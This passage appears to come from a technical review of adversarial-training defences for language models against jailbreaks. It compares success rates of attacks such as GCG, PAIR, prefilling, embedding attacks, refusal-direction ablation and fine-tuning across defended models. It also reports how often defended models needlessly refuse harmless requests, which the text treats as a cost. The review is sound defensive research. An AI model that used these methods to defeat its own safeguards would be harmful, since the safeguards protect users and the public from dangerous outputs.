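Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which succeeded more often after that training. PAIR disguises the request, and a model that has practised refusing plainly worded requests may have learned little about disguised ones. The perturbations made the largest difference on PAIR, cutting its success rate by 11 points. With standard errors of about one point, this is unlikely to be chance. The 6.7-point gap on prefilling is less certain, with standard errors of 1.6 and 2.1 points on the two rates. Prefilling remained the most successful attack on the fully trained model.

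The MMLU score fell by 2.6 points, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly. The model still answered almost all of the benign requests used to measure the compliance rate. These requests are a demanding test because GPT-4 wrote them to resemble the harmful ones in style.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. The original Llama-3 scored 8.9 per cent under StrongREJECT and 54.0 per cent under the HarmBench judge with PAIR, and 19.7 and 59.6 per cent with GCG. Even StrongREJECT's lower rates may be too high. When Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers it had counted as successes, they estimated that in some cases most were false positives, so a rate of 3 per cent could include very few harmful answers. A low rate doesn't mean the model is safe from an inventive person, since they still found ways to jailbreak it by hand, including one that presented the request as a question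 about history.

### The Llama-2 comparison with R2D2

The Llama-3 experiments introduced embedding and hidden-layer perturbations at the same time, so the results can't show which of them helped. The Llama2-7B-chat experiments include a model with embedding perturbations only, as well as R2D2, which trains the model on prompts produced by GCG. The table gives success rates in per cent under both judges, with StrongREJECT first.

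| Attack | Original model | R2D2 | Refusal training with embedding perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.0 |
| PAIR | 17.7 / 39.0 | 6.5 / 18.0 | 3.0 / 17.7 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 / 59.4 | 7.3 / 21.5 | 4.3 / 14.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 / 22.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 2.1 |
| GCG | 16.8 / 41.7 | 0.7 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 8.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 / 94.9 | 2.6 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

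R2D2 does best against GCG, the attack it trains on, and against AutoPrompt, which searches in a similar way. Training on embedding perturbations does as well as R2D2 or better against PAIR and prefilling, although neither attack changes embeddings. Training on one kind of text attack seems to give extra protection against that kind, while training on embedding perturbations protects more evenly across attacks.

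Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding the hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness. However, embedding perturbations alone had already held every attack's success rate to 4.3 per cent or less, as measured by StrongREJECT, so the addition could have lowered any rate by at most 4.3 points. Under the HarmBench judge there was more room for improvement, especially on PAIR. Adding the hidden-layer perturbations also raised compliance with benign requests from 94.4 to 96.2 per cent and lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586. Most of the advantage over R2D2 on this model therefore came from perturbing only the embeddings.

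Every refusal-trained model in these experiments was trained with both a toward term and an away term, so the results don't show how LAT would perform with a simpler loss. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding LAT to R2D2, but the training was unstable. They used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found the method sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

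Measured by forward and backward passes, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training. Embedding perturbations took 9 times as much, with or without the hidden layers. R2D2 therefore took about 730 times as much computation as the full method, though this count ignores how well the work runs in parallel. In GPU hours, which developers pay for, the ratio was about 36.

### An attacker with a target and one without

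To test whether the target matters, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with an untargeted inner attacker. The resulting model was about as robust as the targeted one against most attacks, or slightly less so, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG. It lost less general performance than the targeted model, though more than a model given plain refusal training.

One possible explanation is that the defender's away term, −log(1 − p), has little effect on improbable completions. If the untargeted attacker mostly finds perturbations that produce nonsense, the model gets little practice in abandoning a harmful answer. That practice should matter most against prefilling and GCG, which both try to make the model begin such an answer. The explanation fits the two failures, but nobody has tested it, for instance by measuring the away term's gradient under each attacker.

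The untargeted model may also have been less robust and more capable simply because its training was milder. A larger bound might have made it more robust but less capable, until the two objectives gave similar results. A fairer test would tune each attacker's bound until the two models had the same MMLU score and then compare how often attacks succeed. Without that test, the result is moderate evidence for a harmful target, and only for one model.

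Casper and colleagues found that untargeted LAT usually improved on ordinary adversarial training, both in performance on clean data and in robustness to attacks unlike those in training. They varied where the perturbation was applied but kept its objective the same, so their comparison doesn't show which target to choose.

Sheshadri and colleagues' other two applications suggest that a rough target can be enough. For backdoor removal, they used general harmful text as the target and scored the answers with a reward model, which gave safer answers higher scores. On one of five backdoored models, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT, while the score without the trigger hardly differed between the two methods. For unlearning, they used documents on hazardous biology as the target and tested Zephyr-7B with multiple-choice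 questions. Accuracy fell from 62.5 per cent to 37.4 with an unlearning method based on gradient ascent and to 26.9 with LAT added, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not remove it. After at most 20 training steps on the same two documents, accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent without LAT and 55.4 per cent with it.

### Training against the refusal direction

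Refusal-feature adversarial training ablates the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The ablation replaces the search for δ and takes only one subtraction at each layer, so it uses almost no compute compared with projected gradient descent.

Its developers argue that this ablation approximates the worst-case perturbation. It is exactly the worst case if refusal depends only on the score of a linear probe along r̂ and the perturbation bound ε equals r̂·h. Among all perturbations of length ε, −εr̂ lowers that score most, and when ε equals r̂·h, this is the ablation vector.

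Real models only partly meet that condition. Piras and colleagues obtained harmful answers about twice as often by pushing activations past a probe's boundary as by ablating the difference in means. They didn't hold the two attacks to the same length, so the gap doesn't directly measure how far ablation falls short of the worst case, but it shows that an attacker with the weights can do far more damage than ablation does. If ablation seldom stops a model from refusing, training on it would also expose few failures.

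A training perturbation doesn't have to be the worst one to be useful. The developers report that the trained models are significantly more robust to adversarial attacks, and they attribute this to safeguards that depend less on a single feature. This is plausible, since successful GCG suffixes also suppress the refusal direction. But training could also reduce the loss by moving the refusal signal to a neighbouring direction. Attacks using the old vector would then fail, but the model would still depend on a single direction. The developer can guard against this by recomputing the direction as the weights change. Testers should also fit a new direction to the finished model instead of reusing the original model's.

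### From embedding attacks to text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to text by training five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and attacking them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. (This AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm and is different from the AutoDAN in the AdvPrefix experiments.) Both CAT and CAPO made the models substantially more robust to all three attacks. In the best cases, no attack succeeded, though with 40 requests per test, this is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.

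PAIR and AutoDAN generate whole prompts, often with a story or a role for the model to play. These prompts are very different from the small shifts that the training attacker makes to each embedding, so robustness to them is better evidence of generalisation than robustness to GCG, which optimises for the same kind of affirmative opening as the training attacker.

R2D2's training took 299 times as many forward and backward passes as CAT's or CAPO's. The R2D2 model also often refused harmless requests, which the usual tests had missed because they applied the chat template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness. The template is a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and in real use it wraps harmless questions too. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the clipped, imperative style of HarmBench, applied the template and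 counted refusals by hand. They found that the CAT and CAPO models refused far less than the R2D2 model, and concluded that R2D2 had overfitted to the safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful requests.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that training on GCG prompts doesn't inevitably cause such refusals. Their R2D2 version of Llama-2 complied with 93.8 per cent of benign requests written to resemble harmful ones, almost the same as the 93.6 per cent after plain refusal training. They started from a different model and counted refusals by matching phrases, so the two studies don't contradict each other outright.

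Fu and Wang (2026) have since trained their own CAT models and tested them more widely, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They used six models, six text attacks and 100 requests, and ran each attack prompt five times. CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The table shows the results for two of the attacks. Its last column is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

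| Model | GCG, before → after CAT | PAIR, before → after CAT | Win rate, before → after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 3% | 42% → 5% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% → 18% | 21% → 4% | 64% → 42% |

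The robustness carries over, but with a large loss of utility. Four of the six models gave worse answers than Davinci003 to ordinary requests more than half the time. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT maintains utility, but they relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass even if its written answers have become terse or evasive. They also used MT-Bench. Fu and Wang trained fewer parts of each network and set looser cut-offs on the loss, so their models may not be typical of CAT. Some of the drop could come from excess refusals, which would lower the win rate without any loss of knowledge. A developer who looked only at MMLU could easily miss a drop this large, whatever its cause.

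### A theory of continuous adversarial training

Fu and Wang also offer an explanation of why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes in text. They replace the language model with a single attention layer without softmax, and the conversation with a regression problem. A prompt consists of N solved examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a new input x_q. Within a prompt, every answer follows y = w·x, but w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work out the answer for x_q from the examples.

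The model first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix W. In training, an attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding of each example and tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In testing, a different attacker changes the last M inputs themselves, each by at most ρ. This attacker represents a person who appends a suffix to a prompt.

The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on the training loss, from a convenient starting point. Let σ₁ to σ_d be the singular values of W after training, which are the factors by which W stretches its inputs in different directions, and let σ_min be the smallest. The error under the suffix attack is then at most of the order of

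(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. For a given W, training against stronger perturbations of the embeddings therefore improves the guarantee against changes to the inputs.

This is a real link between the two kinds of attack, but a weaker one than Fu and Wang's statement that embedding perturbations "provably enhance" robustness. A lower ceiling on the error doesn't prove that the error itself falls. Their own solution also suggests a less flattering reason for the robustness. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs of variance one, many examples and an embedding that multiplies by σ, the trained model predicts approximately

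σ² / (σ² + ε²) × the correct answer.

With σ = 1, the model predicts 80 per cent of the correct answer at ε = 0.5, half of it at ε = 1 and a tenth at ε = 3. It becomes harder to mislead because it gives less weight to the examples, and as ε grows its prediction approaches zero whatever the prompt contains. A model that always predicts zero has bounded error, and the added constant in the theorem is large enough to cover it. A language model that refuses every request is robust in much the same way. The theory doesn't predict how much usefulness is lost for a given amount of robustness, and the win rates above show that the loss can be large.

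The theory also doesn't cover the choice of target. Its training attacker is untargeted and maximises the error of the correct output, whereas CAT's attacker aims for a harmful completion. Fu and Wang acknowledge this difference but regard the two problems as very similar. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, however, training with an untargeted attacker was associated with much weaker protection against prefilling and GCG.

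The bound does suggest a change to the training. It is smallest when no singular value is very large and none is very small. With ε = 1, for example, singular values of 2 and 0.5 give a ratio of 15.1, while two values of 1.25, which have the same mean, give 1.4. Fu and Wang therefore add the spread of the singular values to the loss:

L_ER-CAT = L_CAT + β Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is their mean and β sets the weight of the new term. The extra computation is small, at 87 to 203 seconds on runs that took at most about 17 minutes.

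The results are mixed. Compared with CAT, the new method raised the win rate from 37 to 65 per cent on Vicuna and from 16 to 29 per cent on Mistral, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often, especially on Vicuna. On Llama-2 it lowered the success rate of every attack with almost no loss of quality. On Llama-3.1, whose results Fu and Wang do not discuss, the win rate fell from 46 to 30 per cent and the new model was no more robust overall.

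The new term may not have caused the gains. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in the new method. A lighter adversarial loss would by itself probably produce a more useful and slightly less robust model, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied β from 0.2 to 1.0, neither usefulness nor robustness followed a clear trend. They attribute this to the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales gradients. But AdamW rescales the gradient of the whole loss, so it doesn't cancel the relative weights of two terms that act on the same parameters. GCG's success rate on Vicuna was between 12 and 17 per cent at five of the six values of β and 30 per cent at the other, so differences of a few points between methods may be noise. A run with the lighter adversarial weight and β = 0 would show whether the singular values matter.

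## Tests of defended models with attacks they were not trained on

A model can resist an attack and still be unsafe. The attack may have aimed at a target the model was trained against, such as an affirmative opening, while other harmful answers could still be elicited. The optimiser may also have missed an attack that would have worked. A third possibility is that the capability really is hard to reach, because training suppressed it deeply or removed it. These explanations are difficult to tell apart with text attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats Nicholas Carlini's point that finding adversarial text is a hard discrete search, so it is unclear how anyone could check that a model resists all of it. Latent attacks avoid the discrete search, and evaluators have used them on defences that looked strong against text attacks.

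### Circuit breakers under a better embedding attack

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defence, tested it with an embedding attack that aimed for an affirmative response. The attack succeeded on 15.7 per cent of requests against a defended Mistral-7B and 9.6 per cent against a defended Llama-3-8B. It had no bound on δ, and Fort's results suggest that such an attack should be able to make a model produce almost any short text. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, treated the low rates as a warning sign for the same reason.

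The modified attack replaced ordinary gradient descent with steps that use only the sign of the gradient, because the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. It started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of repeated letters, and it generated 20 answers, one every five steps, instead of relying on a single answer.

| | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
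|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The changes didn't include the target completion, so the original evaluation failed because of its optimiser and settings. The prefix loss also contributed, however. With the old starting text, the attack met the loss's objective because the defended models wrote the target correctly, but they then kept producing the repeated letter. The continuation was worth reading only with the new starting text.

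Schwinn and Geisler report results only for the new optimiser and the new starting text combined, so the effect of each is unknown. The starting text is itself an instruction to comply, and testing it without optimisation would have shown how much it achieves alone. The final increase to 100 per cent mostly reflects repeated attempts, since one harmful answer among the 20 counts as a success. The judge probably didn't inflate the result, since a manual check found one false positive among 20 answers and three false negatives among 20 others.

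The same attack reached 100 per cent on three models without circuit breakers, so by this measure the defence gave no protection. Circuit breakers still give some protection against text attacks. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), GCG succeeded on 3 to 7 per cent of requests for the defended Llama-3, with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. BEAST, which builds its suffix with a beam search and needs no gradients, succeeded on 9 to 17 per cent. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, also finds that circuit breakers lower the success of most attacks, though not always to zero. GCG's low success rate is partly due to its optimisation target, because the REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues did much better with the same search. The rest could be because the defended model is harder to attack through text alone.

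### The released LAT model and attempts to reproduce it

Sheshadri and colleagues released their Llama-3 model, so other teams can attack the same weights. *MixAT* (2025) did this and introduced a rival defence of the same name, which adds embedding perturbations to paraphrased jailbreaks during training. It also retrained LAT and CAT from their public code. The tests used 40 HarmBench requests, made directly and through six attacks, and counted the requests for which at least one method succeeded. The table gives selected results for Llama-3-8B.

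| | Undefended | CAT, retrained | LAT, released | LAT, retrained | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 20% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 45% | 30% | 22.5% | 30% | 0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5% | 25% | 52.5% | 0% |
| At least one method | 90% | 82.5% | 40% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 98% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 40% |

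The released LAT model is much more robust than the original, but for 16 of the 40 requests, at least one attack still succeeded. No single attack in the table succeeded on more than ten. Because different attacks succeed on different requests, reporting each attack separately overstates how well a defence would hold up against someone who tries them all.

CAT appears to protect against attacks that share the target used in its training. Its training attack optimises for an affirmative opening, as GCG does, and CAT lowered GCG's success rate by 40 points. It did not lower the success rate of PAIR, which has no fixed target. The contrast was similar on Qwen2.5-14B, where GCG's success rate fell from 70 to 5 per cent and PAIR's only from 82.5 to 72.5 per cent. PAIR also writes a different kind of prompt from GCG, so the target may not fully explain the difference. The pattern is not universal,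 since Fu and Wang's version of CAT did protect Llama-3.1 against PAIR.

MixAT's robustness depends on its training data in the same way. It defends best against the persuasive paraphrases it was trained on and worst against GCG, which was not part of its training. Adding some GCG prompts to the training data cut GCG's success rate from 22.5 to 2.5 per cent.

The retrained LAT model is less robust to attacks than the released one, although it lost more accuracy on two sets of school science questions. The published code produced even worse results on Zephyr-7B. With one version of LAT, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5 per cent of requests. Another version reduced this to 52.5 per cent, but the model's MMLU score fell to 22.9 per cent, which is below chance. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is sensitive to its settings, and these results suggest that the released model's robustness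 depends considerably on careful tuning.

Needless refusals are also more common than the developers' tests implied. The released model answered all 40 harmless questions in one set but only 63.6 per cent of XSTest, a collection of harmless requests designed to expose excessive refusal. MixAT answered fewer still, so part of its lead over LAT may come from refusing all kinds of requests more often. With only 40 harmful requests, the gap between 25 and 40 per cent amounts to six requests.

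### A second comparison of targeted and untargeted LAT

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested untargeted LAT, targeted LAT and ReFAT on Llama-3-8B in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. ReFAT, the refusal-feature training described earlier, comes from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) and recomputes the refusal direction at intervals during training. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, then on AdvBench requests. The adaptive attack in the last row uses random search to fit a prompt template to the model.

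| | Undefended | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 4.4 / 9% | 1.3 / 8% | 0.2 / 3% | 0 / 4% |
| GCG | 20.8 / 28% | 2.5 / 26% | 0 / 4% | 0 / 7% |
| PAIR | 62.4 / 78% | 39 / 40% | 11.3 / 27% | 23.9 / 28% |
| Adaptive attack | 91.8 / 76% | 85.5 / 77% | 12.9 / 67% | 88.1 / 65% |

Targeted LAT beats untargeted LAT in every row, which supports Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that a harmful target helps. However, this is the same base model, and the two methods differ in more than their targets. Targeted LAT also refused 44.6 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 37.2 per cent for untargeted LAT and 10 per cent for the original model.

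The adaptive attack's results on targeted LAT are hard to believe. Yi and colleagues used the same weights for both sets of requests, yet success rose from 12.9 per cent on the first to 67 per cent on AdvBench. AdvBench isn't simply easier for this attack, which succeeded less often there against the undefended model. Success against SmoothLLM, a defence that changes the prompt rather than the weights, also rose, from 12.6 to 87 per cent. When such different defences both fail on only one set of requests, the cause is more likely to be a difference in how well the search ran than a difference in robustness.

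Yi and colleagues' own defence includes a correction, applied while the model answers, that is meant to reduce needless refusals. Without the correction, the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 13.8 to 67.9 per cent. A step that makes a model more willing to answer shouldn't protect it this well, so the correction may have disrupted the attack's search. On Mistral-7B, however, removing the correction lowered the attack's success rate.

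Results for attacks with the same name aren't always comparable. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 82.5 per cent of requests to the undefended Llama-3 in the MixAT tests, but on only 5.2 per cent in Yi and colleagues' HarmBench tests. The most likely reason is that the MixAT tests used many templates for each request and Yi and colleagues used few.

### How LAT changes the refusal signal

An attacker with access to a model's weights can ablate the refusal direction instead of crafting prompts, and training might change how well this works. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained on embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

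They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first two components accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in the LAT model, about 54 per cent in the original model and about 49 per cent in the model trained on embeddings.

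Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to disperse the refusal signal, but concluded that it made the signal easier to capture with a single vector. The individual components fit that conclusion less well, because the first component's share of the variation rose only from 49 to 54 per cent, while the second's rose from 5 to 20. Most of the added concentration is therefore in a second dimension, which a single vector at right angles to it would miss. The harmful and harmless instructions also came from different datasets, AdvBench and Alpaca, so some of the variation may reflect writing style.

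To attack each model, they computed its difference-in-means direction at layer 14 and ablated that direction everywhere. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model that supplied the direction | Original model | Trained on embeddings | Trained with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
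| LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The evidence for the greater vulnerability is weak. The LAT model refused 16.9 per cent of requests under its own direction and the original model 20.4 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

Comparing every model under its own direction is also misleading, because the directions aren't equally good. The model trained on embeddings appears the most robust at 38.1 per cent, but it refused far less when the attacker borrowed a direction from either of the other models. Its own activations simply gave a poor estimate of where its refusal signal lay. An attacker with the weights would use whichever direction works best. On that basis the original model refused 10.8 per cent, the model trained on embeddings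 13.7 and the LAT model 16.9, which reverses the order that the paper's conclusion suggests. (The LAT model never faced a direction from the model trained on embeddings, so its worst case could be lower.)

The differences are small compared with the overall result. Every model had at least one direction whose ablation left it refusing less than a fifth of the requests. These refusal rates don't measure how many of the other answers were harmful.

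### Do latent attacks predict text attacks?

A latent attack takes seconds, while a thorough set of text attacks takes half an hour per request, so it would be useful if latent attacks predicted how well text attacks work. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that they or others had trained to forget hazardous biology. They ran five text attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which change activations or weights. Each embedding or hidden-activation attack used the same perturbation δ for all questions, so that δ could not simply supply the answers.

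Success rates for embedding attacks, hidden-activation attacks, pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated positively with success rates for text attacks. Text attacks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the highest success rate of any text attack, and the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The set of three with the smallest prediction errors was BEAST, PAIR and an embedding attack.

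Correlations were weaker for a private AISI text attack that most of the team couldn't see. The predictors that held up were pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. Latent attacks therefore somewhat predict how models respond to text attacks, but they weren't the best predictors for an unfamiliar one. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because nearly all the models are successive checkpoints from eight training methods.

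The result didn't clearly carry over to refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the test on nine versions of Llama-3, including the released circuit-breaker and LAT models, and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of their five text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack.

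Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested a larger sample of 33 models, again including the released LAT model. They combined six text attacks, tried 727 prompts for each of 300 requests, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. They then measured how well three low-compute tests predicted the outcome: an embedding attack, prefilling, and direct requests with no attack. Across model families, direct requests predicted the ranking of models best, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The embedding attack and prefilling reached 0.79 and 0.90, respectively.

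An embedding attack is therefore a good predictor of vulnerability to text attacks, but it ranked models no better than counting how often they complied with direct requests, provided there were at least 50 requests. With fewer, the embedding attack ranked models better, because robust models almost never comply and a small sample often records zero. It also gave the better linear fit at any sample size. However, an embedding attack can only rank models if it sometimes fails. Schwinn and Geisler's attack reached 100 per cent on every model they tried, defended or not, so it could not be used to rank them.

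### Separating the explanations

An evaluator can find out why an attack failed by changing the attack's target and search one at a time. If the same search with the same budget succeeds with a new target, such as a judge's score, the old target was at fault. If a stronger search succeeds with the old target, the original search was too weak. The evaluator should run the same tests on the undefended model, because a better target or search helps there too. If the stronger search is a latent attack, it should find one perturbation for many requests and be scored on requests that were not used to find it.

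| Why the first attack failed | New target, same search | Same target, stronger search | Brief fine-tuning on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had trained against the target | Success rises | The model writes the target but may not continue harmfully | Capability returns quickly |
| The optimiser failed | Little change | Success rises | Capability returns quickly |
| The capability is hard to reach | Little change | Little change | Capability returns slowly or not at all |

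A new objective helped GCG defeat circuit breakers, and a better optimiser helped the embedding attack do the same. Neither *MixAT* nor Yi and colleagues tested LAT models by changing the target while keeping the search fixed, so GCG's zero success rate on those models in their tests could be due to the familiar affirmative target, a failed search or real robustness.

Fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether a capability survives. Che and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each of their eight unlearning methods and updated it once on 64 harmless biology texts. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight. One update on such texts could hardly have taught the missing facts, so the models must have kept most of that knowledge. Fine-tuning for up to 16 steps reversed more than 30 points of the apparent forgetting for every method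 that had preserved general ability.

Adding LAT to RMU didn't help in this test. The model trained with RMU alone scored 26 per cent on the hazardous questions, 34 after the best text attack and 57 after the best tampering attack. With LAT, the scores were 32, 39 and 64 per cent. The attacks recovered about as much from both models, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made unlearned knowledge harder to recover. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the nine models tested for refusals on 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for at most 16 steps. This beat the best of the five text attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, including the one trained with LAT.
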